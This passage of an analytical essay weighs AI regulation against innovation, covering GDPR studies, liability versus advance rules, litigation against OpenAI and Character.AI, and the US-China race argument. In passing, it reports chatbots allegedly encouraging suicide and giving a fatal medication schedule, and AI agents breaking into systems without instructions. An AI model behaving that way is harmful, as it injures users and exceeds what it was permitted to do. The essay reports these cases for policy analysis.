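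Some of the decline may be investment that moved to America. Suppose Europe and America each had 100 deals a month, and the law led investors to shift ten of them from Europe to America. Europe would then have 90 deals and America 110. Europe's deals would have fallen by about 18% relative to America's, although Europe lost only 10% of its deals and the worldwide total did not change. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to suspect this. It found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners to Europeans, who presumably understood the local rules better.

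That is still a loss for a European founder who wanted American money and advice, but it is weaker evidence that regulation reduced total innovation worldwide. Jia and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by keeping lax data rules although all might be better off with strict ones.

Early results also spread quickly. In November 2018, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen*, which put the fall in money invested at more than 50%. It relied on a draft study, which could have included only a few months of data after enforcement began. The fuller study found the effect was largest in the first six months, though some of it lasted into 2019.

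### Did Europe regulate itself out of the race?

Critics of European rules usually make the broader claim that regulation explains why Europe has so few large technology companies. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Misguided Tech Legislation is Still a Bad Idea* counts only six European firms among the top 50 AI start-ups and reports "no sign of any positive benefits" from the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which people often attribute to stricter regulation.

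The legal scholar Anu Bradford replies in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that other differences explain more than regulation does. She points to Europe's weaker capital markets, its fragmented single market, bankruptcy laws that make failure costly, and less success in attracting skilled migrants.

The figures on capital support her. According to Jia and colleagues, venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. The GDPR is too recent, and its effect too small, to explain this gap. Even if it had halved EU venture investment throughout the decade, removing that effect would raise the EU's figure only to 0.4%.

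But the reply does not show that regulation in general is harmless. Bankruptcy and immigration rules are laws too, and Europe's market is fragmented partly because each country has its own rules. A European start-up may suffer from too much regulation even if little of it concerns technology. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed both weak venture finance and the regulatory burden on young technology firms. Jia and colleagues also cite BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, which says that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and paperwork as their greatest challenge. BusinessEurope lobbies for employers, so it has an interest in that answer, but the firms' complaints probably have some basis.

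The GDPR was partly an attempt to make data protection law more uniform across the EU. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had written into its own law in its own way. A company selling in several countries may have benefited from having one set of rules, so a comparison that treats the GDPR purely as an added burden is incomplete.

### Can rules produce innovation?

The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to find better methods, a claim known as the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that has to reduce its waste might discover that it was throwing away useful material. They argued that such savings may cover part of the cost of complying, or even exceed it.

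This argument combines a modest claim with a bold one. There is fairly good evidence for the modest claim, that regulation leads to some innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review of research on environmental rules by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technology. Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR had a similar effect, with firms patenting more in fields related to compliance and firms that bought digital services from Europe spending more on research.

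At least in the short run, the GDPR is a counterexample to the bold claim that regulated firms end up better off, because profits fell at the same technology firms. Patent counts can also be misleading, because a new tool for recording consent counts as an invention even though a firm may need it only because of the law. Frey and Presidente suggest that the GDPR increased innovation in processes, while the app study found a decline in new products. If so, the total number of patents would hide a change in what people invented.

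Abiri goes further than this evidence allows when he writes that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", the electric-car makers, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Standards surely helped create demand for electric cars, but so did subsidies and cheaper batteries. The venture studies found money moving away from the more regulated market.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, call regulation the foundation of innovation. They favour regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and avoids fines as long as it follows the agreed plan. This could plausibly help a small firm that cannot afford much legal advice. But they also define innovation as responsible innovation, so a profitable product that violates people's rights does not count. Under that definition,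 rules that protect rights can hardly reduce innovation, even if they lead to fewer new products.

### Rules that nobody can predict

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence on how regulation affects innovation mixed. They find more consistent evidence that firms invest less when they do not know what the rules are or how officials will enforce them.

The mechanism is the same one that Sunstein borrowed from finance to justify precaution. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a product that will earn 130 if next year's rules are mild and 80 if they are harsh, and the two are equally likely. Investing now yields an average profit of 5. If the company waits a year, it can see the rules first and invest only if they are mild, which yields a profit of 30 half the time, or 15 on average. It should wait unless the delay costs more than 10. Suppose instead that the government announces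 a rule today under which the product will certainly earn 105. The average profit from investing now is still 5, but the company gains nothing by waiting, so it invests at once.

The GDPR was uncertain in this way. It requires firms to take "appropriate" measures in light of the risks and the state of the art, without listing them. Jia and colleagues note that start-ups often depend on the big platforms' approach to compliance, and that many platforms announced theirs only around the day enforcement began. Some of the damage the GDPR studies found may therefore have come from vagueness, and clearer drafting might have avoided it.

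Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study from outside data law, which found that the first medical device of a new kind spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones. The delay shrank when regulators issued objective guidance, so in that case more rules made approval faster.

The finding has limits as a guide to policy. One of the studies they cite concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, a subject far from AI law. A clear rule can also be a bad one, since a total ban removes uncertainty but also blocks the product. And the prospect of future regulation creates uncertainty even where no rule exists, so a government cannot remove it just by repealing rules. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen make this point about Trump's December 2025 order against "burdensome" state AI laws. The order threatened those laws without replacing them, so it may have left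 companies less sure of what they must do.

### What a small firm pays

Companies have to read the law, write policies and keep records, and much of this compliance work costs about the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The large firm pays about 41 times as much, but it may have a thousand times the revenue. If the smaller business took in $20 million a year and the larger one $20 billion, compliance would cost 8.5% of annual revenue for the first and 0.35% for the second.

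Better data also suggest that the GDPR burdened smaller firms more than larger ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised the cost of data less for larger firms. Frey and Presidente found that profits fell more at smaller firms when they measured size by employees or assets, but not by sales. Facebook hired about 1,000 people in response to the law, which few of its competitors could have done.

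Estimates for AI laws are harder to check, because they are mostly forecasts. Colorado's 2024 act would have been a useful test, but it never took effect. A forecaster has to assume how many firms a law covers, how many hours each duty takes and how much of the work the firms would have done anyway. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities pays only for the additional paperwork, so counting the full cost of testing would exaggerate the law's burden. Multiplying the first year's cost by ten to get the cost of a decade would also be a mistake, given how quickly the GDPR's effect on profits faded.

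How much a rule slows innovation probably depends most on how many firms it covers. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, according to Demirer and colleagues, whereas the federal reporting proposal that Winter and Bullock described would have reached about five. A rule for every business that uses AI to screen job applicants would fall between the two, though its effect on small firms would probably be closer to the GDPR's. Losses from the GDPR are therefore weak evidence against a rule for a handful of frontier developers, but they are quite relevant to a broad law like Colorado's first act.

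Exempting small firms from regulation reduces their burden, but they may then avoid growing past the exemption's threshold. In France, companies with 50 or more employees face additional labour rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used patent records to study firms on either side of that threshold. Firms just below it innovated less, apparently because success would have made them grow past it. The lost inventions were mostly minor improvements, since a firm with a radical idea expects to grow far beyond 50 employees and so has less reason to stay below the threshold.

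The GDPR seems to have discouraged radical inventions instead. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some firms turned from radically new products to incremental ones. The two sets of rules may have had different effects because the French rules penalise growth, while the GDPR made unfamiliar uses of data risky. For AI, a threshold based on training computation would at least let developers hire freely, though it might still tempt some to train models just below it.

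### The benefits nobody counted

All of these studies measure outcomes for firms or their products, such as profits, new apps, deals or costs. None of them subtracts the harm that the law prevented. Janßen and colleagues say their estimate is a cost for policymakers to weigh against other aims, and Frey and Presidente take no position on whether privacy regulation makes society better off.

Some of the measured losses may even be benefits. If European firms store 26% less data, there is less for thieves to steal or companies to misuse, which was part of the law's purpose. An app that disappeared might have been a useful game, or a copy of another game that sold its users' locations. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, although part of that change continued an earlier trend. Johnson reports some objective improvements in privacy across the literature,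 but they are difficult to value.

Additional production costs of €18.1 billion come to about €40 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Many Europeans might pay that for more control over their data, and many others would rather have the money. The €40 does not include the loss of any apps they would have loved but did not get because of the law. If there were such losses, they would change whether the law was worth it.

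Physical safety is easier to measure. Eguiluz and colleagues note that the odds of a fatal crash on a North American airline flight were about 1 in 25,000 in 1959, while the odds in the United States and the EU have recently been about 1 in 29 million. They give regulation much of the credit. Better engines and decades of experience must have contributed too, but investigators could at least study each crash and see whether a new rule prevented the next one. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, so researchers could measure the costs of an AI safety rule within a year or two but would have no disasters to compare, whether or not the rule was working.

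## Can lawsuits and general laws replace rules made in advance?

Lawsuits appeal to people who favour deregulation in large part because they cost little until somebody gets hurt, whereas rules made in advance cost money from the day they take effect, even if the harm never comes. Instead of special rules for AI, these people mainly propose relying on existing law. Thierer told the House subcommittee that every state has general laws able to deal with real harms from AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had advised that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI "just as they would in any other context".

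These laws cover many kinds of harm. An injured person can sue a company for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, or under product liability law if its product was defective. State attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. Civil rights law bars employers from discriminating against older applicants, whether a manager or a program rejects them, and using AI to clone a voice for a scam is still fraud. Thierer would have states use such laws against harmful uses of AI and stop imposing audits and impact assessments on its development.

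In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) defends this view, which he calls "a defense of doing less". He traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. Drawing on Hayek, he doubts that legislators know enough to write good rules early, and he would rather let judges extend old principles case by case. He also worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator or rules to serve its own interests, and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules that should constrain them. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, adds that courts face less risk of capture than legislatures or agencies.

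Courts are probably harder to capture, although a large company can afford to litigate longer than the people suing it. A bigger difficulty is that a company may learn what it should have done only after somebody has sued. The economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that when courts make errors, unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from entering a market and innovating. Safety standards that a government sets in advance can then increase innovation. *Unsettled Law* (2024) questions whether legal frameworks that often predate computers suit generative AI, which has many purposes and is trained on enormous datasets.

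An article in Lawfare cites the elevator as an example of a public panic that led to extensive case law and regulations. The example is a poor fit for the argument that case law alone is enough, since inspectors still check elevators and few passengers seem to object.

### Where use ends and development begins

General laws often apply to the manufacturers of a tool as well as its users. The distinction between use and development seems clear for ordinary tools. If someone forges a cheque with a printer, the police arrest the forger, not the printer's manufacturer. But product liability law concerns how a company designed its product, so a verdict against a chatbot's design would affect development much as a regulation would.

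Civil rights law can also apply to AI developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant who blamed screening software for more than 100 rejections sued the software's supplier, not the employers who used it. In 2024 a federal judge let some of the discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that the supplier acted as the employers' agent. Anyone who wants general laws to apply fully therefore has to accept that developers can be sued under them.

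General-purpose models make the distinction harder to apply. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers first developed many of their tools for AI that does one task. A regulator can study how employers use a hiring program, but a model that writes essays, code and medical advice has no single use to study.

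It may also be unclear whom to prosecute when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without instructions, because criminal law usually requires intent and no person misused the agent. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent such attacks.

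### When lawsuits work better than rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation will control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly follows these factors. Lawsuits mostly deal with typical accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment should also face direct regulation.

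One advantage of lawsuits is that the threat of damages gives a company a reason to act on what it knows about its product, which is normally more than any official knows, without an official having to learn it first. This advantage is smaller for frontier models, because even their developers cannot fully predict how they will behave. The government may also know things a company does not. Thierer himself wants federal officials to oversee frontier models partly because those officials have access to classified intelligence that could bear on AI safety.

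The second factor, ability to pay, weakens the case for relying on lawsuits more. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and cuts the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from 10 to 5, so society saves 5 by spending 2. But a firm with assets of 100 can't lose more than 100, so its expected payment falls only from 1 to 0.5. The firm skips the precaution because it would spend 2 to save 0.5.

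*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay for most of them. It might also spend too little on safety after building the plant.

The result depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care, so taking the precaution removes its liability. The table shows how much a firm in the example would save by spending 2 on the precaution, assuming a court would find the firm negligent if it didn't.

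| Firm's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 |

A firm needs assets of at least 400 to take the precaution under strict liability but only 200 under negligence. Negligence has a different weakness, which Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents*. Courts ask whether a firm was careful, but seldom whether it should have carried on the activity. Suppose the product in the example would earn the firm 4. After paying 2 for the precaution, the firm makes a profit of 2 and owes nothing for accidents, so it launches the product. But the product still causes an expected loss of 5, which leaves society worse off by 3. Shavell notes that the same problem affects research and development, because courts would struggle to set a standard of care for it. A developer that took every precaution courts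 expect could therefore escape liability for deciding to train a model that was too dangerous to train.

The largest AI developers could pay for almost any single death or fraud, so ordinary liability should influence them. A start-up that adapts somebody else's AI model might not be able to. No company could pay for an engineered pandemic, and Shavell's model predicts that even the richest firms would take too little care to prevent harms of that size. The model leaves out some motives, such as the wish of a developer's staff to survive the pandemic themselves. No one knows how far those motives make up for the missing liability.

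### Whether anyone would sue

A person suing normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. A court might have to decide whether she followed the schedule, whether that killed her, and whether she would have stopped the medication anyway. This harm is fairly easy to trace because there was one victim and presumably a written record. Causation could be harder to prove if a model helped a criminal plan an attack, because the victims might never learn that the model was involved.

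If victims in the example could win compensation only 30% of the time, even a firm with assets of 1,000 would save only 1.5 under strict liability by taking the precaution, so it would skip it. Shavell proposes raising damages to make up for the cases that escape liability, which here would mean damages of about 3,333. But a firm worth 1,000 cannot pay that much, so the remedy does not help with the largest harms.

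Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, may block some suits. It protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A chatbot's answer is harder to attribute to somebody else, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Cases in between are uncertain, such as when a chatbot repeats a false accusation from another website.

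Contracts also affect who pays. A business that builds a service on a developer's model often accepts a cap on what the developer owes it. The cap does not bind a third party injured by the service, but it can leave a small business paying most of the bill. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, which matters more for surveillance and weapons than for commercial AI.

Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, makes lawsuits even less effective. Someone can remove the model's safeguards and use the model anonymously from another country. The victim could sue the original developer but would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse, and no court order could retrieve the copies. The English Crown faced a similar problem with the printing press, since copies of a pamphlet were already circulating by the time anyone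 could punish the printer. The Crown's solution of licensing printers was oppressive, and Dickinson's warning about panicky laws fits it well, even though the problem it addressed was real.

### What it costs, and who insures it

Shavell's last factor favours lawsuits in one respect, because nobody pays for a court case unless harm occurs, while firms and regulators pay for compliance every year. But court cases are expensive, and several estimates that Shavell cites find that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that ordinary insurance would be a better way to compensate people if lawsuits did not also deter carelessness. Relying on lawsuits could save a lot of money if they replaced a law as broad as the GDPR, but little if they replaced a reporting duty on a few AI developers.

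Compulsory liability insurance could solve much of the problem of firms that cannot pay. If the firm with assets of 100 had to insure against the full harm of 1,000, a fair premium would be 10 without the precaution and 5 with it. The precaution would save the firm 5 in premiums, so the firm would spend the 2 that the precaution costs. Few such firms would buy this insurance voluntarily, since nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay.

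This works only if the insurer can see whether the firm took the precaution. If it cannot, it must charge the same premium either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because its own 100 is no longer at stake. Shavell's example is an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its nuclear operators. An AI insurer could probably verify that a developer had tested a model, but judging whether the tests were any good would be harder.

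Insurers also have little experience to draw on when pricing the risk of a catastrophe. At the start of 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. If insurers use these clauses widely, more AI firms will have only their own assets to pay for lawsuits.

Shavell's other remedies include minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties and direct regulation of safety. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that using lawsuits and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little about each firm, and lawsuits miss some harms and cannot recover enough for others, so each makes up for some of the other's failures.

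### The suits against OpenAI

American litigation over AI is already extensive. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe 13 complaints filed in two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida sued in June over similar concerns, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents private plaintiffs, accuses the company of negligence in the death of a 15-year-old.

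These suits are good evidence for Thierer's claim that existing law applies to AI. Iowa has also brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But consumer protection law works best against a company that made promises. A developer that said nothing about safety would give an attorney general much less to call deceptive, so a duty to publish safety plans could make later lawsuits easier to win. The complaints also draw on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's own admissions, and lawsuits often depend on information that someone disclosed earlier.

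Lawsuits are also slow. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023 over social media's effects on teenagers, and a landmark settlement came only in August 2026. Settlements also leave the law unclear. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge took the significant step of treating the app as a product for claims about its design. But the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death. Judges can gradually improve the law through their decisions, as Dickinson describes, only if cases reach a decision.

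### Two European directives

The EU has partly abandoned its attempt to make AI lawsuits easier. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

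The revised Product Liability Directive survived. It applies to products companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These rules solve much of the problem of proof in a case like the epilepsy suit.

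The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination, so someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program must bring a claim under other laws, which the withdrawn directive would have helped with. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in it.

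### Asking for immunity too

The case for deregulation is weaker when its supporters also try to limit lawsuits. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. The administration opposes any new federal AI regulator and warns that "open-ended liability" could cause excessive litigation, Digital Health Insights reported. It also wants to stop states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their products, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) says the framework would shield developers from lawsuits.

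The shield might be narrower than that. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that states could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers. But the law firm Alston & Bird finds it unclear how far the provision on third parties would displace state law, and *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the framework's categories broad.

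A reasonable argument for the provision is that few people would want a printer company to pay for every forgery. But many criminals cannot pay for the harm they do. When an injurer cannot pay, Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who have assets and some control over the injurer's conduct. A developer that can block a user or refuse a request has some control, at least while the model runs on its own servers. Protecting the developer completely from liability would remove its financial reason to use that control.

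An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*; Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). In the worked example, a firm with assets of 1,000 takes the precaution because doing so saves it 5. Under this bill, the firm would save nothing by taking the precaution, unless a court would call skipping it reckless. The protection would also apply to the harms that are already too large for most firms to pay for.

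Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Some members of Congress also want more liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

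Some people who want fewer advance rules don't want companies to be immune from lawsuits. Thierer told Congress that it could consider "tailored liability rules", and Dickinson's argument depends on victims being able to sue. Limiting a company's liability can be justified if the company gives enough in return. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think meeting a government safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from lawsuits completely, and at other times only reduce its penalties. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident, but reactor owners must hold federal licences, carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims. Under SB 3444, a developer could get protection by publishing reports, without having to meet a government safety standard.

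## Would regulation cost a country the race with its rivals?

A safety rule could prevent more harm at home than it causes and still be a mistake if it let a hostile country take the lead in AI. American officials and companies have used this argument against AI rules in general, and it has probably persuaded more politicians lately than any of Hayek's arguments.

Vice President JD Vance made a well-known version of this argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025 (transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and said nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for spying, propaganda and war. Vance named no country in that passage, but when Senator Ted Cruz announced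 a hearing later that year, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The companies said much the same in their submissions to the government on its AI Action Plan, which Abiri quotes. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", said state AI rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to displace state laws on frontier models. The finished plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, still supported some regulation, including stricter enforcement of export controls on chips and federal evaluation of the security risks of frontier models.

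The argument runs roughly as follows. The country that leads in AI will gain military and economic power, and its values will shape the technology. Safety rules slow the developers who obey them, and China will not slow its own developers to match. American safety rules therefore shift power to China, which would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers a lot, and developing the technology first makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three premises.

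### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's main evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that it shrank because methods keep getting cheaper, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

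The figures for 2026 mostly support him. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the gap "effectively closed". That judgement is based on Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model in March and 1,464 for ByteDance's, according to The Next Web (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found larger gaps, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The latest figure is from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

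| Date | Source of the estimate | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Arena | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Arena | 1.7% |
| March 2026 | Arena | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3% |

The figures in the table don't form a single trend. Bloomberg Intelligence put the average gap over the previous 12 months at 10% to 15%, and those months include March, when Arena showed 2.7%. The Arena percentages are also a bit misleading, because Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the March gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without any model changing. On the usual scale for such ratings, the March gap of 39 points means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

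It is more useful to measure the gap in time here, since the argument is about delay. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use, so a company that keeps its strongest model to itself may be further ahead than they suggest.

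Some of the catching up may be copying. In September 2026 Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reported that American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this was not the only explanation. If the accusation is right, American progress pulls Chinese developers along with it, and a rule that made American companies guard their models better would lengthen the lead. Vance himself promised in Paris to protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse". (Abiri cites these words as a claim that only American leadership can keep the country safe, which is not what Vance said.)

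So Abiri seems right that nobody has kept a long lead in the quality of public models. But a country with ten times its rival's computing power can run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally good model, which gives it an advantage in work such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

Short leads are also a problem for Abiri's side. If China is four months behind, a rule that delayed American developers by six months would leave them two months behind. He can reply that the Americans would then catch up as quickly as the Chinese did, and under present conditions they probably would.

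### How much delay would a rule cause?

The studies of the GDPR suggest that the cost of a rule depends heavily on how many firms it covers and how clear it is. Abiri adds examples of regulation that saved time. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may well have been better firms to begin with. Abiri also gives figures from IBM, which cleared data for use much faster after adopting common standards, but this was the company's own programme and offers little evidence of a law's effect.

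Abiri's best example is the American drug regulator, whose median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and fixed review deadlines. A well-funded regulator with a deadline clearly works faster than one without. Yet 9.9 months is more than twice the four-month gap in the Mozilla estimate, so a frontier model developer could accept everything Abiri says about drugs and still object to a similar approval process for AI.

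Few of the rules in dispute would work like that. The federal reporting proposal that Winter and Bullock described involved occasional emails, which could hardly make anyone lose the lead. A state law on software that screens job applicants doesn't delay the training of the next frontier model either, whatever it costs employers. The race argument is strongest against a long approval process for the most capable models, but OpenAI and Google used it against state laws in general or against every state law on frontier models.

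### Would being first make a country safer?

Abiri concludes that leads last months rather than years, but a lead of that length would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. Four months would be more than a fifth of that period.

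A constant lead in time can also become a growing lead in ability. Suppose the leading country makes 4 units of progress in its first four months, then 8, 16 and 32 in the next three four-month periods. A rival on the same path but four months behind trails by 4 units at first and by 32 a year later. If some threshold in that range brings a decisive military advantage, the leader gets there first and might be able to stop the rival from following. Nobody knows whether research would accelerate like this or whether such a threshold exists. Still, this is the best reply to Abiri, and the fact that Chinese developers caught up quickly in 2024 doesn't refute it.

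The same model shows why speed could be dangerous. Training a stronger AI system is risky because nobody yet knows its properties, and keeping a system in use adds further risk every month. Safety research reduces both risks. A developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of ability, but it also spends more months at that level, which adds risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts more weight on the safety research lost to speed. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

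A country can also use a lead to slow down. With a four-month lead, American developers could pause for most of that time to test a worrying model and still be first. This is a good reason to want a lead, even for people who worry about AI safety. But it justifies racing now only if somebody will make the companies pause later, and a government that has given up its power to regulate them would have to rely on them to do so voluntarily.

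Abiri answers several other arguments for racing, with mixed success. He rejects the claim that democracies must build advanced AI first to give it good values, arguing that models leak or get published and other people then strip out the safeguards. That is persuasive for models anyone can download, but less so for one that stays on a well-guarded server. In response to the claim that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, he says they already have it and still can't fix the models' faults, but this doesn't show that access is useless. His example of the 1975 Asilomar conference is stronger. Biologists who had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed there to resume them under graded containment, and both the research and the precautions continued.

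His least convincing claim is that regulating early brings strategic advantage. His evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at a 2023 AI safety summit, but earlier in the article he says that its only binding commitment was to meet again.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which predates any of this rhetoric, describes how competing teams could end up taking risks that none of them wants. Its model has become a standard starting point for research on AI races.

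The model gives each team a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

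Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value of a rival's success to a team depends on "enmity". If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

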